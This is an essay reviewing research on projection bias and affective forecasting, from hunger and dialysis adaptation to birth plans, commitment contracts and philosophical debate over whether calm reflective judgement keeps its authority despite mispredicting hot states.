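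In *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases* (2015), Busse, Pope and colleagues studied more than 40 million vehicle sales. They found that the weather at the time of purchase strongly influenced whether people bought convertibles and four-wheel-drive vehicles, even though buyers would own these cars through every season. Buyers may have misjudged their future tastes, like the person in the example who buys a tent on an enthusiastic day. But Busse and colleagues recognised that snow could also draw buyers' attention to four-wheel drive without changing how much they expect to enjoy it, and it is hard to tell from sales figures which explanation is right.

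Acland and Levy found two opposite errors in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance* (2015). They paid people to go to the gym and asked them to predict how often they would go after the payments ended. People predicted far more visits than they made, which Acland and Levy attributed mainly to present bias that people did not foresee. But the paid visits had also helped people form a habit. They kept going more often than before but had not predicted this increase, so they had underestimated how much their tastes would change. This second error was smaller, so the overprediction hides it in the total number of visits.

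### The evidence for each state

The evidence is strongest for hunger. In the Amsterdam study and Fisher and Rangel's laboratory study, people made real choices about food and erred in both directions. An α of about 0.3 to 0.4 is a reasonable but imprecise starting point for snacks. The catalogue estimates are similar but concern weather, which is not itself a visceral factor.

One careful experiment on tiredness separates misprediction from present bias. For craving, the smoking study supports the claim that calm people underestimate it, while the studies of opioid patients show mainly that people's present state affects their forecasts. None of these craving studies gives a value for α, and the figure for snacks may be a poor guide to drug craving.

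The evidence about pain is weaker than the large ice-water result suggests, because it depends on a small control group and on people's lack of experience. The evidence that pain fades from memory comes mainly from the distracted group. The dancing experiment is strong evidence about fear of embarrassment, but not about fear of physical danger. Studies of arousal have repeatedly found changes in what people say they would do, but they haven't found that calm people mispredict what they will do. The gym survey doesn't settle whether calm people underestimate thirst, because the thirsty group may have been the one that was wrong.

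## When calm people expect too much suffering

In the studies of hunger, craving and embarrassment, calm people tended to underestimate what a hot state would do to them, but healthy people seem to overestimate how bad a serious illness would be. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) cites a 1978 survey about dialysis, the treatment in which a machine filters the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. On a scale from 0 to 1, patients rated their quality of life at 0.56, while healthy people guessed it would be 0.39.

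Psychologists use "impact bias" to mean overestimating how strongly and how long an event will affect one's feelings. One cause is that people overlook adaptation, the gradual return of feelings towards their usual level while the new circumstances continue. Another is focalism, thinking about the event and forgetting everything else that will occupy one's mind.

Impact bias can lead even calm people to make bad decisions. Riis and colleagues gave the example of a patient with a bowel disorder who overestimates how miserable life would be after a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel through an opening in the abdomen. Such a patient may be too reluctant to have the operation.

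### Measuring mood on dialysis

The survey ratings don't show who was wrong, because patients may exaggerate how well they are doing, whether to avoid seeming like complainers or because good moments stand out in their memory. Riis and colleagues therefore measured mood as it happened. For a week, 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education carried a palmtop computer that beeped at random times, usually once in every 90 minutes. At each beep, they rated their mood from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Afterwards, they estimated their average mood in a typical week and in some imagined circumstances.

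| | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Mood measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Estimate for a typical week | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Estimate for life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Estimate for a life without kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

Healthy people expected dialysis to lower their mood by 1.05 points, from 0.67 to −0.38. The measured difference between healthy people and patients was 0.13 and not statistically significant. A study of this size could miss a modest difference, but its figures imply that the true one is unlikely to exceed about 0.32, less than a third of what healthy people expected. Healthy people also predicted a mood that was unpleasant on average, when the patients' was pleasant. This kind of mistake is unusual, because people predict very accurately whether an event will make them feel good or bad, according to Happier Lives Institute's *Affective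 forecasting* (2025).

The patients also misjudged adaptation. They thought they would have been much happier if they had never been ill, estimating their mood at 1.16, but the healthy group's measured mood was only 0.83. Apparently the patients didn't realize how much they had adapted to their illness.

Only 35 per cent of the patients the researchers approached agreed to take part, so the volunteers might have been unusually cheerful. However, patients who declined gave their typical mood an average of 0.74 on the same scale. Patients might also have lowered their standards, calling a moment "very pleasant" when a healthy person would call it "slightly pleasant". Riis and colleagues couldn't rule this out, but doubted it because the gap had persisted in other research with more clearly defined scales. All the patients had been on dialysis for at least three months, so the study doesn't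 show how they felt in the first weeks.

It also doesn't show that dialysis does patients no harm. Riis and colleagues noted that people also care about meaning, achievement and identity, and someone who dreads illness for those reasons may not be making a mistake. Smith, Jepson and colleagues (2008), in *Mispredicting and misremembering*, found that kidney patients' quality of life improved less after a transplant than they had expected, but it did improve, so they were right to want one.

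### One bias, two directions

Projection bias, which makes the planner undervalue crisps after lunch, can also make a healthy person too gloomy about dialysis. The healthy person's present state is that of someone who has not adapted to it. With α at 0.4, the forecast is

0.6 × (dialysis once adapted) + 0.4 × (dialysis before adapting)

The second value is lower than the first, so the forecast is too low. The planner underestimates how much hunger will change them, and the healthy person makes the same mistake about adaptation.

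Projection bias of this strength probably can't explain the whole error, though. If mood ratings stand in for utilities, the healthy group's forecast gives

−0.38 = 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4x, so x = −2

That is the bottom of the scale, so someone new to dialysis would have to feel very unpleasant at every moment of the week. Healthy people also underestimated their own everyday mood by about 0.2, and if the same bias lowered their forecast, x would be −1.5. This is still extreme for a treatment that, according to Riis and colleagues, usually causes only minor discomfort. Either α is larger for illness than for snacks, or something else is adding to the error.

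The cause of the remaining error is uncertain. Focalism could explain it. Dialysis takes about nine hours a week, during which patients can read or watch television, and a healthy person may picture those hours and forget the other 159. But Riis and colleagues cited two studies of illness and disability that made this explanation less plausible.

### Feelings, choices and attention

Van Boven and colleagues thought that impact bias and empathy gaps only appear to contradict each other. Studies of impact bias usually measure how people say they feel, while studies of empathy gaps measure what people prefer and do. Someone who is asked to dance in front of an audience can make the situation more bearable by dismissing it as a silly experiment, or can escape it by refusing. People who don't foresee that they will dismiss it expect to feel worse than they will, and people who don't foresee that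 they will refuse expect to dance.

The ice-water experiment fits part of this account. People who had not felt the water were too willing to endure it, but they didn't overestimate the pain.

People also sometimes underestimate their feelings, and the distinction between feelings and choices doesn't explain why. Van Boven and colleagues described research in which people who had recently ended a relationship underestimated how bad they would feel on Valentine's Day. In another study, people who had turned down a gamble underestimated how displeased they would be to learn that they would have won.

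Van Boven and colleagues suggested that attention might explain both errors. Valentine's Day keeps reminding people that they are single, and an audience keeps reminding a dancer that others are judging them. Calm people underestimate an emotion's effect when the situation holds attention on whatever makes the emotion stronger, and overestimate it when chores, work and conversation draw attention away. This explanation fits more of the findings than the distinction between feelings and choices does. To test it, however, researchers would have to predict where people's attention will go. Otherwise they could explain an error in either direction after seeing the result.

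### How much of the bias comes from the questions

Some of the evidence for impact bias may reflect how researchers ask about feelings. In a typical study, people imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general" some time after it. Later, they report how happy they are in general, without any mention of the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) suspected in *Accuracy and Artifact* that people take the prediction question to mean how they will feel when thinking about the event.

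They tested this with 394 students who supported Barack Obama or John McCain in the 2008 American presidential election. Three weeks before the election, the students predicted how happy they would be if Obama won. A few days after he won, some reported how happy they were in general and others how happy they were about his election. When asked about their happiness in general, McCain's supporters were far happier than they had predicted, by 1.44 standard deviations, and Obama's supporters were less happy than they had predicted, by 0.48 standard deviations. When asked about the election, McCain's supporters had predicted their feelings almost exactly, and Obama's supporters were slightly happier than they had predicted.

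In a second study, Levine and colleagues asked students how they had understood the general question. Depending on the wording of the possible answers, 75 or 81 per cent said they had taken it to be about the election. Levine and colleagues also combined 84 earlier studies and found a large overestimate, of 0.80 standard deviations, when people reported their general feelings after a delay. When people reported their feelings about the event itself, or reported any feelings immediately afterwards, the average error did not differ significantly from zero. (A correction to *Accuracy and artifact* has since appeared.)

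The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, who had done much of the original research, replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that this analysis left out contrary studies and misclassified others. They calculated that people overestimated even their immediate feelings about an event by about 0.50 standard deviations. In *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013), Levine, Lench and colleagues disputed that figure and pointed out that even with Wilson and Gilbert's changes, the error was larger for general feelings after a delay.

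Part of the dispute was about how soon a feeling stops being immediate. In a new experiment, Levine and colleagues asked people to predict how bad they would feel after reading an article about a child's death. The predictions averaged 4.92 on a nine-point scale. People who had just read the article reported an average of 4.33, which was not significantly different, but those who watched a neutral video for two minutes after reading it reported 2.93. The results suggest that the forecasters predicted their initial feelings fairly well but did not foresee how quickly those feelings would weaken once something else occupied their attention.

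Later research supports this distinction. *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings* (Lench, Levine and colleagues, 2019) reports on 643 students who were waiting for exam grades and 706 Americans around the 2016 presidential election. Participants were better at predicting the intensity of their emotion about the event than its frequency or its effect on their mood. The error about mood also grew as time passed, as would be expected if people were overlooking adaptation.

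The criticism hardly weakens the dialysis study. Riis and colleagues asked people what percentage of a week they would spend in each of five moods, which is hard to mistake for a question about how they would feel when thinking about their kidneys. The criticism is a bigger problem for the older survey, because "quality of life" can mean different things to a patient and to a healthy person.

### Treatment preferences that change with illness

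People who overestimate the misery of illness could decide in advance to refuse treatment they would later want. In a survey of 5,373 older Americans, analysed in *Life‐Prolonging Treatment Preferences and Their Association With Health Care Utilization* (Skolarus, Lin and colleagues, 2025), 69 per cent said they would reject all life-prolonging treatment if they were severely disabled or in severe pain. Some of them may be underestimating how well they would adapt to a disability, though severe pain may be harder to adapt to.

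However, people don't always want treatment more as they get sicker. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients*, a review of earlier research, reports that roughly half of patients wanted life-sustaining treatment. Older or weaker patients were more likely to refuse it, while more stable outpatients tended to accept it. The review compares different people across different studies, so it doesn't show how any one patient's wishes changed. But if adaptation were the main influence, one would expect the opposite pattern.

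Most people's wishes may also be fairly stable. Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu (2021), in *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment*, followed 5,646 older adults with living wills, which record treatment wishes in advance. Over eight years, 700 of them (about 12 per cent) changed their reported preference on whether to limit treatment. This may understate how often illness changes people's minds, since not everyone in the sample became seriously ill, and people may change their minds without updating their living wills.

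A bad forecast of suffering is only one possible reason that preferences change. *Older patients and intensive care* cites research in which people often overestimated how well resuscitation works, and some changed their minds about it after learning the realistic outcomes. They had misjudged the treatment rather than their future feelings. An 89-year-old woman quoted in *Finding a 'new normal' following acute illness* had become more afraid of being alone at home after she collapsed and went into hospital. She had learned something about her risks, but she was also frightened, and we can't separate the two from an interview.

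*The stability of care preferences following acute illness* also describes a woman in her late seventies who didn't want to go into hospital, but had once been in so much pain that she thought, "Do what you like". Her case is a closer example of the cold-to-hot empathy gap. Someone who writes a refusal of treatment in advance may therefore both overestimate how miserable a lasting disability would make them and underestimate what they would agree to in order to stop an hour of severe pain.

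### Which way a calm forecast is likely to err

A calm person probably underestimates how much a short drive state, such as hunger or craving, will change what they want and do, and probably overestimates how much a lasting condition will lower their mood. No single correction fits both errors. Telling people that everything unpleasant will be worse than they imagine might help a smoker prepare for craving, but it would make a healthy person's forecast of life on dialysis even less accurate, because that forecast is already more than a point too low on the mood scale.

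Duration is only a rough guide, though. Riis and colleagues accepted that there are undoubtedly some circumstances to which people cannot adapt. Noise may be one of them. Suppose someone thinking of renting a flat on a busy road expects the traffic to bother them a great deal. A friend who knows about impact bias tells them they will get used to it. If each passing lorry draws their attention again and the irritation never fades, the original forecast was right and the friend's correction makes it less accurate.

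A lasting condition can also include short hot states. Someone whose relationship has just ended may have a better year than they expect but a worse Valentine's Day. Someone with a chronic illness may be in a good mood most of the time and still underestimate how much an attack of pain will change what they do. It makes sense to forecast the ordinary days and the bad hours separately. The forecast for ordinary days depends on how often they will think about the condition and whether their reaction to it will weaken with time. The forecast for the bad hours should cover what they will feel, want and do.

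## What happens when people are held to their calm plans

If calm plans are a good guide to people's interests, people should usually be better off when those plans prevail. Researchers have an unusual chance to check this in childbirth, because they can ask a woman about pain relief weeks in advance, during severe pain, and afterward.

### Preferences before, during and after labour

Christensen-Szalanski (1984), in *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values*, asked 18 women how they weighed avoiding pain against avoiding anaesthesia. About a month before giving birth and in early labour, they preferred to avoid anaesthesia. In active labour, their preference shifted towards avoiding pain. A month after the birth, they again preferred to avoid anaesthesia.

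Christensen-Szalanski explained the reversal by people's tendency to discount delayed outcomes, which makes pain relief matter more to them as it becomes immediate. He suggested that the values women express in labour may not represent their long-term preferences. On this reading, the women's answers before and after the birth show what they really cared about, and their answers during labour were a temporary departure from it.

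The same data can be read the opposite way. The women's first and last answers may agree because they were comfortable both times, in which case the last answer adds little independent support to the first. They felt the pain they were weighing against the anaesthetic only during active labour.

The timing of the change doesn't establish whether an empathy gap or present bias explains it. If relief became more attractive as it drew closer, some women should have changed their minds in the days before labour, and none did. That favours an empathy gap over gradual discounting. But the β model of present bias gives extra weight only to what is immediate, so it also predicts a sudden switch when the pain arrives.

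The study is also small, and it recorded women's preferences but not whether those who had an anaesthetic were glad of it. Some of the women may have been responding to how labour was going as well as to the pain.

Calm plans don't always favour going without pain relief, either. In *Childbirth Satisfaction during the COVID-19 Pandemic in a Hospital in Southwestern Spain* (2022), a study of 116 women, 73 per cent had planned to have an epidural, an injection near the spine that numbs the lower body. About 71 per cent of the women followed their plan, whether it was to have an epidural or not. *Getting it right with discrete choice experiments* tests whether surveys can predict who will have an epidural.

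### Satisfaction when the plan gives way

A more direct test compares women who kept to a plan with women who abandoned it. *Maternal Satisfaction and Pain Control in Women Electing Natural Childbirth* (Kannan, Jamison and Datta, 2001) followed 47 women who had chosen to give birth without an epidural. During labour, 23 kept to that plan and 24 asked for an epidural. The women who had the epidural reported much less pain, yet 88 per cent of them were less satisfied with the birth than the women who had gone without.

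This is limited evidence for the calm plan, because nobody assigned the women to keep or abandon it. Those who asked for an epidural may have had harder births, and Kannan and colleagues listed longer labour and unexpectedly severe pain among the likely reasons for their dissatisfaction. These women might have been even less satisfied if they had been refused the epidural.

Another likely reason on the list was that women felt they had failed by asking for an epidural. The plan itself can cause that disappointment, since a woman who had never planned to do without an epidural would have no plan to break. If a woman was less satisfied for this reason, her lower satisfaction was a result of having made the plan and is little evidence of whether the plan was right.

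Larger reviews have the same problem. *Pharmacological pain relief and women´s birth experience* (Ugarph Edfeldt, Gustavsson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 18 studies with 15,136 women. Women who received pain-relieving drugs had a worse birth experience in 12 studies and a better one in two, while four found no link. The reviewers drew no conclusion from this count, because the studies measured satisfaction in different ways and none had a low risk of bias.

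They also pointed out that severe pain both leads women to ask for relief and makes the birth worse, so relief can look harmful when the pain is the cause. They discussed a Swedish study of 2,541 women in which pain lowered satisfaction but epidurals did not, after the analysis accounted for both.

Random assignment would remove this problem, but only two of the 18 studies used it. In a Brazilian trial of 70 women, those who received a combined spinal and epidural anaesthetic were more satisfied than those offered drug-free pain relief. In a Spanish trial of 89 women, those given pethidine, an opioid, with the sedative haloperidol were less satisfied than those given a birthing ball. The two results hardly conflict, because the treatments were so different. Neither trial tested what happens when a woman changes her mind.

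*When birth is not as expected* (Webb, Ayers and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies that compared the expectations women reported before birth with what happened. Women whose births differed from their expectations tended to be less satisfied, and three studies linked the mismatch to symptoms of post-traumatic stress. In a Norwegian study of 1,700 women, for instance, those who had wanted a caesarean but gave birth vaginally had more of these symptoms eight weeks later, although fear of childbirth, depression and anxiety explained part of the difference.

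The woman who wanted a caesarean didn't get one because her doctors refused or events prevented it, whereas a woman who planned to avoid an epidural and then asked for one changed her mind and got what she wanted at the time. Studies that count both as unmet expectations can't show that holding the second woman to her plan would help her.

Making a plan may still help. *Effect of birth plans integrated into childbirth preparation classes* (2023) reports a randomised trial in Iran with 150 women in each group. Women with a birth plan had an average satisfaction score of 159, compared with 134 for those without one. They were also more satisfied with their husbands and their babies, which suggests that the programme not only improved their care but also lifted their mood or made them more generous in answering the questionnaire. The trial compared having a plan with having none, so it doesn't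 show whether sticking to a plan helps.

In a smaller study, *Obstetric pain correlates with postpartum depression symptoms* (2020), all 72 women received the pain relief they had planned. The 55 who had an epidural and the 17 who did not were equally satisfied with how their pain was managed. Perhaps getting what they chose mattered more than what they chose, but the study had no comparison group of women who did not get the relief they had planned.

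To settle the matter, an experiment would have to hold some women to an earlier refusal of pain relief while they begged for it, and no ethics committee should allow that. Burcher, writing on obstetric ethics, argues that women in labour must be free to depart from their earlier choices. He regards birth plans as records of aspirations that doctors should respect and discuss, and warns against treating them like advance directives.

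### Why looking back does not settle it

Even a month later, when the woman has lived through both states, her own judgement may be wrong because her memory of labour contains errors.

Nordgren, van der Pligt and van Harreveld (2006) reported in *Visceral Drives in Retrospect* that rested people underestimate how much fatigue influenced past behaviour. Participants could not correct for their present state even when told to.

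People looking back on a choice are therefore prone to the same mistake as people planning it. Before labour, a woman may underestimate how much the pain will change what she wants. Afterwards, she may underestimate how much it did, and conclude that she gave in too easily.

This may affect her satisfaction too. In the same research, people who blamed a poor performance on visceral factors were happier with it than people who blamed themselves. If that holds for childbirth, which the researchers didn't study, then of two women who had the same labour and the same epidural, the one who better remembered how overwhelming the pain was would regret the epidural less.

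Her memory of the pain may also follow the peak-end rule, as memories of cold water and colonoscopies did. *In Pain Thou Shalt Bring Forth Children* (2014) reports the same pattern in mothers' memories of labour pain two days and two months after the birth. According to the Association for Psychological Science, the mothers had rated their pain every 20 minutes during labour, which lasted about six and a half hours. The peak and end of those ratings predicted their memories better than the average did.

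Suppose an epidural spares a woman three hours of severe pain after the worst contraction has passed, then wears off before the birth. By this rule, she would remember the labour as almost as painful as if she had gone without, and might decide the epidural had hardly been worth having, even though the three hours of relief were real.

A woman looking back on labour knows things that nobody knew earlier, such as how long it lasted, whether the anaesthetic had side effects and how the baby fared. Her judgement deserves more trust on those consequences than on how bad the pain was or how hard it was to resist asking for relief. Her later approval may have moral authority, but it is not a neutral measure of who was right.

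### Confidence and temptation

Many plans fail, even without a dramatic change of mind, because the planner sees no need to prepare for one. Nordgren, van Harreveld and van der Pligt called the tendency to overestimate one's ability to control impulses "restraint bias". In *The Restraint Bias* (2009), they tested whether this overconfidence leads people to expose themselves to more temptation.

In one of their studies, people entering or leaving a cafeteria chose a snack. They could eat it whenever they liked, but if they brought it back a week later, they would be paid and could keep it. People who had just eaten chose more tempting snacks than hungry people did, and were less likely to bring them back. Apparently they felt safe taking a favourite chocolate bar because they didn't want it at the time.

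A further study changed people's confidence directly, by giving smokers a sham test of self-control and telling some that they had a lot of it and others that they had little. The smokers then watched the film *Coffee and Cigarettes*, and could earn more by keeping a cigarette closer, as long as they didn't light it. The choices ranged from leaving it in another room to holding it between their lips. Those who believed they had strong self-control kept the cigarette closer, and were about three times as likely to smoke as those who believed theirs was weak.

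Because the researchers assigned the feedback at random, the smokers' real self-control can't easily explain this difference. A last study of people who had recently given up smoking is weaker evidence because it measured confidence rather than manipulating it. The more confident participants were less careful to avoid temptation and more likely to have relapsed some months later.

Our planner's calm judgement "I should eat fruit this evening" often comes with another, "I can leave the crisps in the cupboard". The second judgement depends on predicting how hungry they will be, and if that prediction is wrong, the plan will fail even if the first judgement is sound.

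### Contracts that penalise failure

A more cautious planner can give the crisps to a neighbour, or agree to pay a penalty for eating them. Economists call such arrangements commitment devices. They are the nearest thing to an experiment in which people are held to their calm plans, because researchers can offer them to some people at random and see what happens.

In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account. Smokers who signed up paid in their own money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. They got the money back if they passed, and it went to charity if they failed. Only 11 per cent of those offered the account accepted it.

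Even so, the offer raised the share who passed the test by about 3 percentage points compared with a group who received no offer. The difference persisted in a surprise test at 12 months, when nobody had money at stake. If the offer did nothing for those who declined it, the effect on those who signed was about 3 / 0.11, or 27 points. That is a large effect for a treatment the smokers paid for themselves. Roughly two-thirds of the signers still failed and lost their deposits.

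Frank Schilbach's *Alcohol and Self-Control* (2019) describes a three-week experiment with 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India. He paid some of them more on days when a breathalyser showed they had arrived sober. The payments made these drivers more sober during the day and raised their savings by about 50 per cent. Changes in income and in spending on drink did not seem to explain the whole increase, so being sober may have changed how the men handled money.

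Schilbach also let drivers choose between the sobriety payments and a fixed daily sum. About half preferred the sobriety payments even when the fixed sum equalled the most they could earn by staying sober, and about a third did when it was larger. They were giving up money to pressure themselves to stay sober. The drivers had long experience of their own drinking, and their choice is hard to explain unless many of them wanted to drink less than they expected to.

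Results for savings contracts are less encouraging. In *When Commitment Fails* (2020), Anett John offered people on low incomes in the Philippines a savings account with regular instalments, and let them choose their savings plan and the penalty for abandoning it. About 27 per cent signed up. Savings rose substantially on average, but 55 per cent of those who signed up defaulted and paid the penalty. Many had chosen the smallest penalty allowed. John suggested that the penalties were too weak to keep people saving, and that those who fully understood their own lack of self-control saw this and did not sign up.

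A small penalty can leave someone worse off than no penalty, as another invented example shows. Suppose the planner's only alternative to crisps is a rice cake, which is worth 2.5 whether they are hungry or full. The crisps are worth 10 when they are hungry but make the next morning worse by 8. The rice cake is therefore slightly better over the two days, at 2.5 against 10 − 8 = 2.

The planner knows that at ten o'clock they will give the next morning half its weight, but projection bias makes them forecast the crisps at 6.8. They expect the crisps' appeal to be 6.8 − 4 = 2.8, just above the rice cake's 2.5, so they agree to a penalty of 1 for eating them. At ten o'clock, the crisps' appeal is actually 10 − 4 = 6, or 5 after the penalty. The planner eats them, incurs the penalty, and ends up with 2 − 1 = 1. A penalty of 4 would have worked, because it would have reduced the crisps' appeal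 to 6 − 4 = 2, below the rice cake's.

John's explanation concerned people who underestimate their present bias. As the example shows, someone could also understand their present bias perfectly and still choose too small a penalty because they misjudged their hunger. In either case, the goal they set while calm was right by the long-run standard, but they were wrong at the time about what it would take to reach it.

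Some people sign contracts they have no clear reason to want. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), Mariana Carrera, Heather Royer and colleagues offered 1,248 gym members a choice between $80 with no conditions and $80 paid only if they visited the gym often enough over four weeks. Between about a third and two-thirds chose the conditional payment, depending on the number of visits required, and these contracts did increase exercise.

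But Carrera and colleagues also offered contracts that paid only if people went to the gym *less* than a set number of times. About half of those who had accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. It is hard to see both choices as considered attempts at self-control. Some people may have misunderstood the offers, valued them carelessly or wanted to please the experimenters. When the researchers gave people information that made them more aware that they overestimated how often they would go, demand for the contracts fell.

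Carrera and colleagues then estimated from a model that offering the contracts made gym members worse off on average, even though members exercised more. A simple payment for each visit could have increased exercise by as much with less harm to members. The researchers judged welfare by people's long-run preferences, so the contracts failed by the calm planner's own standard.

The smoking and alcohol experiments were only partly successful, since most of the smokers who signed lost money. The others were not complete failures either, since most people who opened John's account presumably did want to save. The better results came where people had long struggled with a habit and the goal was hard to dispute. But none of the four experiments shows that participants enjoyed their lives more. They measured nicotine, sobriety, savings and gym visits, and counting these as benefits assumes that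 the calm goal was worth the sacrifice.

### Regret over too much restraint

Some people keep their resolutions and later wish they hadn't. Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan studied such people in *Repenting Hyperopia* (2006). They use "hyperopia", or long-sightedness, to mean giving the future too much weight.

In one study, people recalled an occasion when they had chosen between work and pleasure, either in the previous week or about five years earlier, and rated how much they regretted their choice. They regretted recent choices more if they had chosen pleasure, and distant choices more if they had chosen work.

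Kivetz and Keinan found a similar pattern when they asked about university holidays. Students tended to regret not having studied or worked more over a recent winter break, and regretted their restraint more when they thought about the break a year earlier. Former students looking back about 40 years had even stronger regrets about not having travelled, spent and enjoyed themselves. The researchers' explanation was that guilt about indulgence fades quickly, while the sense of having missed out grows.

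The timing of regret makes it harder to use as evidence against choices made in a hot state. A person who sends an angry email or eats the crisps may regret it the next morning, when guilt is near its height. Five years later, the same person may have forgotten the crisps but regret leaving a party early to get some sleep.

Distant regret is no more reliable a guide, though. After 40 years, a former student may take the benefit of passing the exam for granted, while still being able to imagine the trip they never took. People who failed to get their degrees because they went on holiday are also less likely to appear among contented alumni. In the study of work and pleasure, participants chose which occasion to recall, so the recent and distant occasions may have differed in more than how long ago they happened.

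In a follow-up paper, *Remedying Hyperopia* (2008), Keinan and Kivetz found that people became more willing to buy themselves pleasures after thinking about how they would feel in the distant future. This extends the original finding, but it is not an independent replication because it comes from the same two researchers. The regrets they measured concerned holidays, work and spending, so we would need a separate study to find out whether people who gave up cigarettes or heroin look back after 40 years and wish they had been less strict.

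## Whether these errors defeat the authority of reflective endorsement

Critics of calm judgement can turn the evidence on misprediction into a short argument:

1. Calm reflection has authority over a person's other wishes because it is better informed.
2. Calm people are systematically misinformed about hot states.
3. Therefore, calm reflection lacks that authority on matters that turn on a hot state.

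Anyone who accepts both premises will find it hard to reject the conclusion. But the first premise gives only one of the reasons for trusting calm reflection, and the conclusion applies to fewer cases than it seems to.

### How much the argument proves

Information matters to how much authority a wish has. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gave the example of a thirsty person who no longer wants to drink from a glass after learning that it holds poison. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, explained why the better-informed wish deserves more weight. If I want something because I have a false picture of it, in a sense I want what I imagine, not what I would get. After lunch, our planner turns down crisps imagined to be worth 6.8, but they will be worth 10 at ten o'clock. Anyone who trusts calm reflection because it considers more has to take this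 error seriously.

The second premise is well supported for hunger but less so for pain and arousal, and healthy people tend to make the opposite error about lasting illness. A calm person may also know more than a hungry one about everything except the hunger, so misjudging hunger doesn't by itself make the calm person the worse informed of the two.

The conclusion needs a tighter limit, because a wrong forecast matters only if it changes the choice. The planner values crisps at 10 when hungry and 2 when full, so the forecast after lunch is 10 − 8α. The apple is worth 7 either way. If the crisps also make the next morning worse by k, the planner wrongly chooses the apple only when

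10 − 8α − k < 7 < 10 − k

which means that k lies between 3 − 8α and 3. With α at 0.4, the planner makes the wrong choice at any cost below 3 and the right one at any cost above it. With α at 0.1, the planner goes wrong only if the cost is between 2.2 and 3. To show that a plan was mistaken, then, a critic has to know how close the options were as well as how bad the forecast was. Even then, the hungry planner doesn't automatically become the better judge, since at a cost of 4 they would wrongly choose the crisps.

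### Authority that does not come from being well informed

Some defenses of calm reflection don't assume that it is well informed. For Frankfurt, an endorsement has authority because it makes a desire the person's own. Noggle's *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition behind such views, that we should judge how well someone's life goes by goals that are not completely alien to them. Suppose Frankfurt's unwilling addict badly underestimates tomorrow's craving. That mistake doesn't make the wish not to be ruled by the craving any less the addict's own.

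After a proven misprediction, an addict can still claim a say over which goals count, but not that the plan will work or be as easy as they thought. The claim to a say can also weaken indirectly. Someone may think of themselves as a person who doesn't need painkillers because they have only ever had mild pain. If they would drop this self-image on learning what severe pain is like, the self-image depended on their forecast of pain.

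The right to run one's own life depends even less on good forecasts. Sobel mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. Her friends may be able to prove that the marriage will fail, but the decision is still hers. Similarly, a patient who has misjudged an operation keeps the right to refuse it. The error gives the doctor a duty to explain the facts and the patient a strong claim to hear them and reconsider.

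However, this right doesn't favour the calm state either, because the planner has it at ten o'clock as well as after lunch. It protects the plan from interference by other people but not from the planner's own change of mind. Holding the hungry planner to the earlier decision requires some further reason, such as a commitment the planner made in order to bind themselves.

### Telling a mistake from a priority

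These claims are easier to assess if we know whether a plan rests on a bad forecast or on what the person cares about. One test is to tell the calm person how much forecasts usually differ from experience. If they then change the plan, it rested on a bad forecast; otherwise, it may reflect what they care about.

Bernheim later used a similar test to define a mistake. As Fumagalli (2025) explains in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Bernheim set two conditions. The person's understanding of the options must conflict with the information available to them, and correcting that misunderstanding must change their choice. The second condition matters because people can be right to reject an option even when they are wrong about it. The planner who learned from a diary how good the crisps would be switched to them when they meant a loss of 1 the next morning, but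 kept the apple when the loss was 4. The forecast after lunch was equally wrong in both cases, but it affected the choice only when the loss was 1.

A woman who plans to give birth without an epidural might learn from her midwife that, in one study of women with the same plan, 24 out of 47 asked for one during labour. If she says she had no idea and would like one after all, her plan rested on a mistake. But she may reply that she knows many women change their minds, and that she wants to try because going through labour without drugs matters to her. Better statistics about pain would not undermine that reason. She may also plan to ask for an epidural if she can't bear the pain, so changing her mind later wouldn't show that she had mispredicted.

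The test can mislead, though, because she may believe the figure about other women but assume that she is different, as smokers do when they overestimate their self-control. The midwife could check by asking her how likely she is to request an epidural. An answer of one in twenty would suggest that she hasn't applied the figure to herself.

Wording can affect the answer too. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites classic research in which people viewed a medical treatment more favourably when told its survival rate than when told its death rate, although the probabilities were identical. Likewise, a woman who hears that half of other women asked for an epidural might make a different plan than if she hears that half managed without one. She may also change her plan to please the midwife. A changed plan is therefore good evidence of a mistake, but not proof.

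The most serious problem is that being told about pain is different from feeling it. The people in the ice-water experiment who had only seen the bucket had a roughly accurate description of the pain and still gave it too little weight. The woman planning her labour could answer every factual question about pain correctly and still make the same error. The test can't distinguish her from someone who fully grasps the pain and thinks the experience is worth it.

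If she asks for an epidural during labour, her request doesn't settle which of these women she is. In severe pain she learns how bad the pain is, but the pain also crowds out whatever made her want to do without drugs, and we can't tell how much each effect contributed to the request. If she keeps her plan after hearing the midwife's information, it therefore deserves respect as hers, though some doubt remains about whether she would have made it with a full understanding of the pain.

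### Would idealised reflection include the hot state?

A defender of reflective endorsement can reply that authority belongs to the judgement the person would reach under idealised reflection, with full information about every state they will pass through, so errors in actual reflection do not undermine it. Sidgwick asked for a forecast that was emotional as well as intellectual, and someone with such a forecast would know exactly how hungry the planner will be.

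David Enoch questioned whether those who base a person's good on that person's desires are entitled to this reply. We replace the battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, any reading would be correct and we would have no reason to fix the watch. Similarly, Enoch argued, if our desires make things good for us, it is unclear why we should correct them first.

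Sobel answered that there is an independent fact to get right, namely what an option would be like to live through. A person can learn that fact without any prior view about what is good. His answer fits hot states well, because how the crisps will taste at ten o'clock is a fact of this kind.

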